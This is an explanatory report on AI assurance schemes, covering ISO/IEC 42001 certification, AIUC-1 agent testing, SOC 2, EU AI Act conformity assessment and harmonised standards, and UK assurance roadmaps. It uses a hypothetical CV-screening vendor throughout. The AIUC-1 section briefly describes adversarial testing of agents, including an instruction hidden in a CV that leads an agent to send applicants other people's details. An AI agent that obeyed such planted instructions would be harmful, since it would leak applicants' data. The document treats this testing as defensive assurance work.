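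| Control | Applies? | Vendor's reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | The tool may overlook qualifications | Test plans and results |
| Records of where data came from | Yes | Several past customers supplied the training CVs | Data register |
| Agreed responsibilities with customers | Yes | Recruiters can change the cut-off score | Contract terms |
| Rules for the responsible use of AI | No | The vendor supplies AI but doesn't use it | None |

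An auditor should challenge the last row if the vendor's engineers write code with an AI assistant. A row that is missing because the vendor never thought about career breaks is harder to notice.

Annex B explains how to implement each control. The University of Edinburgh's teaching slides, *Controls and implementation*, note that this guidance consists mostly of "should" statements and that standards become more prescriptive in specialised fields. Annex C suggests objectives, such as robustness and privacy, and sources of risk, such as the level of automation.

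Readers normally have to pay for the standard. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, costs 242 Australian dollars, so a rejected applicant probably won't buy a copy to find out what the vendor's certificate means.

### The standards around it

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the technical detail to other standards. Besides the ones for risk management, impact assessment and testing, the vendor might use these:

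| Standard | Subject | How the vendor might use it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and vocabulary | To agree with customers on what "AI provider" means |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for machine learning | To measure how complete and accurate its training CVs are |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics of AI systems | To decide which properties of the tool to specify and test |
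| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI life-cycle processes | To organise work from design to retirement |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Governance of AI use | To advise its board |

In CDEI's terms, these are mainly foundational, process and measurement standards. None of them specifies how many qualified applicants the vendor's tool may reject, so the council still has to set that limit.

CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. CEN's members, including BSI, had until September to make it a national standard. The approval didn't make it a harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, which has a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

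### From scope to certificate

The vendor first chooses the scope of its certification, which can cover the whole company, one office or one line of products. If the vendor also sells software for scheduling interviews, it could certify only its work on that software, where mistakes matter less, and still truthfully tell the council that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The vendor has to run its management system long enough to produce records. According to the compliance firm Nexurion, auditors will want to sample these records at the second stage of the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of every kind of management system.

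In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. They check that the scope makes sense, that the vendor has planned its internal audits, and that the statement of applicability matches the risks. If the vendor hasn't yet assessed the tool's impact on applicants, that omission is easier to fix now than later in the audit.

In stage 2, auditors look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. Suppose the vendor's rules require a bias check before every model update, but the vendor skipped the check for 4 of last year's 40 updates. An auditor who examines 5 updates at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. With 15 updates, the chance falls to 14%. A clean audit is therefore better evidence against widespread neglect than against occasional lapses.

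Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, for example if the vendor has never carried out an impact assessment. The certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected it before issuing a certificate. One missing signature would normally be a minor nonconformity, for which an acceptable plan to fix it is enough. Someone who wasn't on the audit team then decides whether to certify.

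The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the management system, and they carry out a fuller audit before renewal. They can also visit at other times, for instance to investigate a complaint. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

This cycle suits frequent updates better than a test of one version does. If the vendor releases a new model every month, its certificate remains meaningful as long as each release goes through the same checks. But the certificate only helps the council if those checks are good.

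### Rules for the certifiers

A certifier has a reason to be lenient because the vendor chooses and pays it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems.

The strictest rules are about conflicts of interest. A certifier can't advise a client it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. Its staff may teach public courses that contain only generic information and may point out room for improvement during an audit, but they may not recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell the vendor that its records of training data are incomplete, but not which software to buy.

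ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to have technical knowledge of AI, a requirement BSI attributes to the market being new. An annex governs how long an audit should take, which matters because a certifier could otherwise win customers by offering a quicker one.

Certifiers need insurance or an equivalent, with cover that reflects their clients' turnover. According to a note, this covers damage from organisational failures to follow ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability, so it offers little to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

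Accreditation bodies can use the same document to assess the certifiers. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee and hired outside specialists for its ISO/IEC 42001 project. Its assessors also watched certifiers carry out audits in the UK, the US, China and India, which is more revealing than reading their procedures. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek, LRQA and Schellman, were close to accreditation, and another 12 were working on applications.

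Certifiers can get accreditation elsewhere too. In TechIntelPro's *UiPath achieves first AIUC-1 certification for AI agent security*, Schellman describes itself as the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. More firms have followed, and *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported another American example in July 2026. The council should check that a certificate comes from an accredited body, since unaccredited firms can also issue them.

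### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

An accredited certificate gives the council reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, and has a way of correcting mistakes. A competent audit with the right scope should also catch vague contracts like the ones the ICO criticised.

The certificate covers the organisation's management system. It doesn't show how well the tool scores CVs or how competent any individual is. AIQI, a group that works with UKAS on AI accreditation, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that even a sole trader's certificate doesn't cover the person's competence.

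Some product evidence should nevertheless exist behind the certificate. The standard requires monitoring, and its definition of performance includes the results of using AI systems as well as the running of the management system. A council considering a certified vendor could ask for:

- the exact scope, to see whether it includes the CV-screening tool
- the statement of applicability, with the reasons for any exclusions
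- the latest impact assessment and test results for the tool
- the findings from the last audit, and what the vendor did about them.

If a vendor refuses to share any of the four, the council has only the vendor's logo to rely on. A small council may have to accept summaries of some of them, because they can contain trade secrets.

It's much less clear whether certification makes AI products better. The case for ISO/IEC 42001 still rests mainly on the sensible idea that well-run companies make fewer mistakes, not on measurements of certified companies' products. The standard appeared in December 2023, so even the earliest three-year certificates are only now coming up for renewal.

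Comparing certified vendors with others wouldn't show whether certification improves products, because careful companies may be more likely to apply and would have better products anyway. A more convincing study would measure error rates and complaints before and after certification, and compare them with those of similar companies that hadn't yet applied, over the same period. An outsider would need to do the measuring, because certified companies may record more complaints just because they have a better system for logging them.

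### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

Some newer schemes examine the product more directly. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round and its founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR.

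According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC publishes the text online, so buyers can read the criteria without paying.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC finds where an agent falls short and helps its maker close the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent to see whether it will invent facts, leak data, use its tools unsafely or obey instructions hidden in the material it reads. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman, the first audit firm to take part, says AIUC uses thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

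Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that auditors must review the agent's live code, settings and logs. It argues that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AIUC-1 audits, but it's right about this limit of ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the controls every year. If a vendor updated its agent monthly, the quarterly tests would cover four of the year's twelve versions. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

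Suppose the vendor built an agent that reads CVs and emails applicants. AIUC's tests are well suited to checking whether an instruction hidden in a CV could make the agent send an applicant other people's details. They are less suited to checking whether the agent shortlists fewer women. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas, which depend more on judgement. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme is closer to the applicants' concerns, at least in its stated criteria for certifying AI products, which include algorithmic bias.

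UiPath, which makes automation software, received the first AIUC-1 certificate. KPMG lists the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor among the standard's other users. KPMG itself became the first of the Big Four accountancy firms to have an agent certified. CFO Dive reports that the agent interviews KPMG's own staff by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but added that it doesn't eliminate risk.

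### An insurer that writes the standard

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance that becomes available with certification. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies whose customers were the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can't help a client fix its AI management and then certify the result. AIUC-1 isn't subject to that rule. Combining the two roles has practical advantages, since the people who know the attacks best can explain how to stop them. But AIUC may find it awkward to fail an agent after advising its maker on how to pass.

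AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a serious argument, since an ordinary certifier has no such stake. But it applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself instead of passing them to other insurers. Liability insurance also does little for applicants who never learn that an agent misjudged them.

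The insurance business could eventually produce some of the missing evidence about outcomes. If AIUC published how often certified agents led to claims, and other insurers did the same for uncertified ones, buyers could see whether certification predicted fewer claims. The comparison would have to allow for differences in what the agents do.

Zeltser has two further criticisms, which also apply to older schemes. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product is assessed and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have the same incentive to please clients, but an independent national accreditation body oversees them. BSI and Schellman work under both standards. Their accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is a good sign of their general competence, but it doesn't cover their work on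 AIUC-1.

### SOC 2 and the accountants' offering

Many software buyers in the US already ask for a SOC 2 report. In it, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report assesses how the controls were designed on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and is usually more useful to a buyer.

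The council could use a SOC 2 report to check whether the vendor controls access to applicants' data. The report wouldn't normally cover risks specific to AI agents, such as hidden instructions in a CV.

On 19 October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a single assurance for AI agents. AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy, however, reports that the offering is still being piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

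| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | A company's controls over its information systems |
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC committees | AIUC | AICPA |
| Who does the checking | A certification body | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the evidence | A licensed accountancy firm |
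| Who oversees the checker | An accreditation body such as UKAS | AIUC | Licensing authorities and peer reviewers |
| How often | Every year, with renewal after three years | Tests every quarter and an audit every year | Usually a new report every year |

The partnership could strengthen AIUC-1, because accountants must follow independence rules and can lose their licences. It also gives buyers evidence about both the agent and the company behind it. But AIUC would still have a commercial interest in the standard, and the accountants have quality problems too. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the credibility of SOC reports. The Journal of Accountancy reports that AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers spot risks in SOC 2 work.

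The SOC 2 criteria may change soon as well. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that AICPA opened a consultation on them in October 2026 and will accept comments until mid-January. A vendor that joins the pilot now may have to show customers a report based on different criteria within a year or two, which would make it harder for customers to tell whether its controls had improved.

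## EU harmonised standards and conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some assurance compulsory. Once its high-risk rules apply, a company won't be able to put a new high-risk AI system on the EU market until the system has been checked against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the company does this check itself.

Suppose the vendor wants to sell its CV-screening tool to a council in Ireland. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Providers can sometimes claim an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, but not for systems that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants does. The vendor would therefore have to meet these requirements:

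| Article | Subject | What the vendor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find out how the tool could harm applicants, and reduce those risks |
| 10 | Data | Check the training CVs for gaps and bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the tool in enough detail for an authority to assess it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Make the tool log its own operation |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Tell the council how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
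| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters understand the scores and overrule them |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each |
| 17 | Quality management | Run the processes that keep all of this going |

### From a legal requirement to a standard

These requirements are deliberately general. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical detail in European standards. The European Commission described how this works in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

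1. The Commission asks a European standards body for standards that support a law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and amended the request in 2025.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard does what the law and the request require.
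5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation gives the standard its legal effect. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to show by its own arguments that it meets the Act.

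The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. According to the European Commission's amended request, it can come from a whole standard or only parts of one. If the vendor follows a cited standard on logging, it still has to show separately that its training data are good enough.

### The two assessment routes

Before selling the tool, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment. Under the first route, internal control, the vendor does this alone. It verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the other requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

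The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before then, although authorities can ask for the documents later. A CE mark on a CV-screening tool is therefore first-party assurance, and the Irish council would still have good reason to ask for an independent bias audit.

The second route uses a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can inspect the training data, ask for more tests or run its own, and get access to the model if it has no other way to reach a conclusion. If satisfied, it issues certificates and continues to audit the provider's quality management.

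| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and most other high-risk uses | Internal control |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, in which case it can choose internal control |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, which may require a notified body |

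Standards also affect who can assess a biometric system. The maker of a face-recognition system generally needs a notified body until the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are all in place. After that, a maker that follows them can assess its own system. Publishing more standards could therefore reduce independent checking of some of the most intrusive uses of AI.

Some product laws similarly let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can do this only if they have also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for that AI.

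Notified bodies need expertise in the systems they assess, so the amendments added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product or biometric use, and others to the technology, such as systems that process text or generative AI. A body with expertise in medical devices may therefore not be allowed to assess every kind of AI in them. Bodies already approved under product laws can assess high-risk AI in those products for now, if that approval covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

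A provider has to repeat either kind of assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A provider that retrains its model every month would benefit from describing those updates, and the limits it sets on them, in the original documentation.

### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

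CEN and CENELEC approved the quality management standard EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Commission can restrict a citation, which removes the presumption of conformity for part of a standard, so providers should read the decision as well as the standard.

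EN 18286 is meant to help providers comply with Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), had a clause for most items on that list. The final text may differ in places, but the draft shows the approach:

| What Article 17 asks for | Clause in the draft | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
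| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 | Decide how it will assess the tool and handle later changes |
| Clear responsibilities | 5.3 | Name the person who can stop a release |
| Risk management | 8.1 | Keep track of the harm to applicants with career breaks, and what it did about it |
| Design control, testing and validation | 8.3 and 8.4 | Set tests for each stage and decide how often to repeat them |
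| Data management | 8.5 | Record how it collected, labelled and filtered the training CVs |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Collect customers' figures on how the tool treats real applicants |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | Tell the authorities if the tool has led to unlawful discrimination |

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, although the standard resembles much of this. It found fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not enough to show compliance with Article 17.

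ISO's management standards define risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the Act, a vendor of software that screens applicants must consider harm to them even if none of them ever finds out and sues.

The two standards also differ in purpose, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI, while in the EN 18286 draft, "quality" means complying with all the Act's requirements for providers. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises people new to regulatory quality management, and that a harmonised standard can't leave arbitrary choices to the provider, such as selecting from a list of controls as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. EN 18286 is also only for providers, unlike ISO/IEC 42001.

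The draft included annexes matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, so a certified vendor doesn't have to start again. The vendor could, for instance, keep its training records and internal audits and add procedures for reporting incidents to the authorities.

The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet some of Article 17's requirements in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. Small and medium-sized companies can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

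EN 18286 may also be useful in Britain, where BSI has to adopt it as a national standard. The British council could write it into its contract with the vendor. Doing so would bring no presumption of conformity, because the AI Act isn't British law, but it would give the council more specific criteria than "good AI governance".

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers processes, so the presumption of conformity doesn't extend to whether an AI system is accurate enough. For the same reason, EN 18286 alone doesn't let the maker of a face-recognition system avoid assessment by a notified body.

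### The standards still to come

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first in a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft (hence the "pr"). It matters to the vendor because Article 17 requires a quality management system to include the risk management described in Article 9. Until the Commission cites a standard for Article 9, the vendor will have a recognised way to organise its risk management, but no recognised way to judge whether it is good enough.

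Other parts of the Commission's request cover data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from the international standards bodies. Smith wrote in late 2025 that experts had agreed on its draft but that the ballot was still a few weeks away, so EN 18286 had overtaken it.

The timetable of EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the other standards could take. It became applicable as a harmonised standard just under a year after its 12-week enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. At that pace, any draft that starts its enquiry after mid-December 2026 will not be applicable by 2 December 2027, when the rules for tools like the vendor's begin to apply. Companies would have little time to use even a standard that arrived just before that date, since they need to design, document and test a system before they can assess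 it.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. By the first date, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard and the Commission had cited none. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the dates and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
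|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The European Union gives late standards as a main reason for the delay. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. Even with a full set of standards, some providers might have had no notified body to assess their systems.

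Postponement was probably better than making hundreds of companies guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant while authorities in 27 countries interpreted it differently. But the delay leaves the people the Act is supposed to protect with less protection in the meantime. An Irish applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects in early 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but can't rely on the vendor having met the Act's requirements.

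Some applicants will wait much longer. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same model. A vendor that launches its tool in November 2027 could supply private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, such as the Irish council, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early, and perhaps to delay improvements that would count as a significant change.

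The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the Commission can issue guidance or write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications but might use guidance to fill gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

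The amendments also require the Commission to ask the standards bodies for additional standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. These could save manufacturers a lot of duplicate testing, but writing them will probably require some of the same experts who are already behind schedule.

### Should a standards committee decide?

Delay is a practical problem, but some critics object to using standards bodies for this work at all. Article 10 requires the vendor to check for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but doesn't specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. If a harmonised standard set a limit, similar to the American four-fifths rule, a technical committee would in effect decide how unequally a tool can treat people and still receive the presumption of conformity.

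Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate this work. In questions printed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complained that there were no meeting minutes or list of participants. It later took its case to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry with a letter published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

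The Commission replied that much of the technical knowledge the work needs is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence because the results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't see, and the Commission acknowledged it holds no official statistics. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why CEO wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

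There is better evidence that other interests take part in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three organisations and an environmental one a total of about €4.2 million a year, though this has to cover their work on every kind of standard, from toys to machinery.

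The organisations that take part in developing European standards do not have equal influence. National standards bodies vote on the standards, while organisations such as the trade union confederation can only comment. The Commission accepts that these organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process. A large company can more easily afford to send an engineer to meetings for three years than a consumer group can.

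The secrecy about participants is harder to defend. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal any participant's identity or employer when they use information from outside the official minutes. CEO asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and the Commission answered that strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a fair objection to banning people with an interest, but publishing their employers' names would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

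The Ombudsman seems to have been only partly persuaded. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though her requests aren't binding.

The standards are also difficult to access. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* is a catalogue page that sells EN 18286 as a download. Drafts are no easier to find, and a reader of Smith's post on the public enquiry had to ask where someone outside CEN could see the text. In 2024, in a case about toy safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that this applies once it has cited a standard, but not to drafts or minutes. By that reasoning, anyone should now be able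 to get the text of EN 18286 from the Commission on request. But people can't use this right to influence a standard, because it applies only after the standard is finished.

The Commission's review is the main public check on the content of the standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 fitted this last criterion poorly because it had clauses on both competence and resources, but Article 17 is itself about the company.

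The Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. Rejecting a late standard is also harder, because companies would have to start complying without it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

There is still a good case for keeping technical detail out of the law. The EU needed a new regulation just to change the Act's dates, and legislation would be a slow way to update a method for testing a language model. Politicians are also unlikely to write a better logging specification than engineers. And if no standard set a limit on bias, the vendor would decide it rather than parliament, subject to any later ruling by an authority or court.

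These arguments are stronger for logging than for bias. The Act already lets the two be treated differently, because the Commission may write common specifications if harmonised standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission could leave test methods to JTC 21 and set the few most contested limits itself, after a public consultation and a vote by member states. That would also take time, and some member states might refuse to agree on a figure, but an applicant could find out who chose the limits and read them for free.

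## Government roadmaps for an assurance market

The EU's AI Act will force some companies to assess their AI, whereas the UK has relied mainly on persuasion. Since 2021 its ministers have hoped that a private market in assurance will grow if the government provides guidance, brings the right organisations together and spends a little money.

### The 2021 plan and its five-year deadline

In its December 2021 roadmap, CDEI wanted the UK to have a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem" within five years. Professional services firms and start-ups would check AI systems independently, with support from regulators, standards bodies and researchers. CDEI also saw assurance as an industry in its own right and compared it to cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. It hoped British firms would export their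 methods too, since ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both grew out of British standards.

CDEI chose six areas for action. The five years end in December 2026, and the results are mixed:

| Area | What CDEI wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Organisations throughout the supply chain ask for evidence about all kinds of AI risk | Growing in some regulated sectors, weak elsewhere |
| Market | Competing providers offer a full range of services | Hundreds of firms, of uncertain quality |
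| Standards | Common ways to measure risks, and management standards to certify against | ISO/IEC 42001 exists, but much of the work on measurement is unfinished |
| Profession | Practitioners are accountable for their work | A code of ethics and a skills framework are in preparation |
| Regulation | Regulators turn their concerns into requirements that somebody can check | Varies by sector, and recruitment has no dedicated regulator |
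| Independent research | Companies open up to researchers who look for risks | The AI Security Institute tests leading models, but only if developers agree |

The government delivered several things CDEI had planned. CDEI published a guide to assurance techniques, and the AI Standards Hub opened in 2022 to help British organisations influence and use international AI standards. The portfolio of techniques followed in 2023, with case studies from companies that had tried them. These resources help vendors that already want to check their products, but give reluctant vendors no reason to start.

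Progress towards an AI assurance profession was much slower. CDEI planned to bring accreditation and professional bodies together in 2021/22 to find the best route. It thought it was too early to choose among accrediting firms, accrediting individuals and creating a chartered profession. The government chose in September 2025, and the group that is supposed to carry out that choice first met the public in June 2026.

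### How big is the market?

The UK government's 2025 roadmap deals only with third-party assurance, but its market figures cover all AI assurance. The government estimated that the market had more than 524 companies, which employed about 12,500 people on this work, or 24 each on average. Their gross value added (GVA), the value of what they produce minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it, was £1.01 billion in 2024. The government also said the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK overcomes barriers to AI adoption.

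The 2024 figures come from the economic study behind DSIT's November 2024 market report. The roadmap gives the totals but not the method, and does not explain how its estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" relates to the 524. DSIT's 2024 report counted only 84 specialised AI assurance companies, so most of the 524 must also do other work. Any total for such firms depends on how much of their income the analysts attribute to AI assurance.

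The government says that third-party providers make up a relatively small part of this market. The £1.01 billion is therefore a poor guide to what British companies spend on independent checks, which is presumably much less. The claim that the UK's market is larger, relative to economic activity, than those of the US, Germany and France is also weak, because a small change in who counts as an assurance firm could alter the ranking.

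The forecast is even less reliable. Growing from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion in 11 years would take growth of about 30% a year and would make AI assurance almost five times as large as the cyber security industry was in 2019, before allowing for inflation. techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024) gave a growth potential of £6.5 billion in its headline, which would take growth of about 18% a year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* includes both forecasts, giving £18.8 billion in the text and reporting that a techUK director expects the market to grow six-fold.

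The six-fold growth forecast seems to depend on removing barriers in the assurance market, and the £18.8 billion forecast on removing barriers to AI adoption in general. If so, the larger figure has little to do with the roadmap, because better training for auditors would have little effect on electricity prices or the state of a company's data.

### Four barriers

The UK government identified four barriers to a good third-party market: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

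Buyers can't easily tell a good provider from a bad one, partly because standards for good work are still developing. The government supported this claim by citing the World Privacy Forum's finding about faulty AI governance tools. That is weak evidence about the market, because those tools came from governments and multilateral organisations, not British assurance firms.

Firms also struggle to hire. An auditor may need to know about machine learning, law, standards and the customer's industry, and few people know about all four. The government added that a field with little diversity may find it harder to notice the assumptions built into AI systems.

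Access to information is a problem for both auditors and their customers. A customer may refuse to share its training data, or may share far more than the audit requires and create a security risk. Some customers have never recorded the information. The government suggested secure computing environments in which an auditor can examine a system without taking any information away, transparency standards such as IEEE 7001, and official guidelines on what to share. The guidelines are the cheapest of these and might help the council's vendor most, because it could agree with an auditor on what to share before a bias audit begins.

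Finally, assurance methods have to keep up with AI, but outside firms see little of how developers build it, and investors have weak incentives to fund new methods. Through a small competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the government had already given four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop bias audits. Their work covered recruitment, health care, finance and higher education, and the results are public.

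All four barriers on this list concern the supply of assurance. The list omits demand, which CDEI had put first in 2021. The government presumably expected better providers to attract more customers, which is plausible for companies that want an audit but don't know whom to trust, though not for companies that don't want an audit.

### What an AI auditor has to know

The government asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to help find out which skills auditors need. They concluded that every auditor needs to understand risks, how to reduce them, regulation, ethics and the relevant sector. Auditors must also be able to judge an AI system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society.

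Beyond that, the jobs need different skills. Governance auditors need leadership and a grasp of strategy because they question senior managers, while model testers need deeper technical knowledge. For the council's tool, an auditor might ask the vendor's directors who can stop a release, and a tester might check how the tool reads a two-column CV. A single qualification could easily be too shallow for the tester and irrelevant to the auditor.

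Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Qualifications in AI governance, cyber security, data science and internal audit each cover part of the job. The UK's official descriptions of occupations list the necessary skills under different jobs, but none describes an AI auditor, so newcomers have no clear way into the profession.

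### Checking the person, the process or the firm

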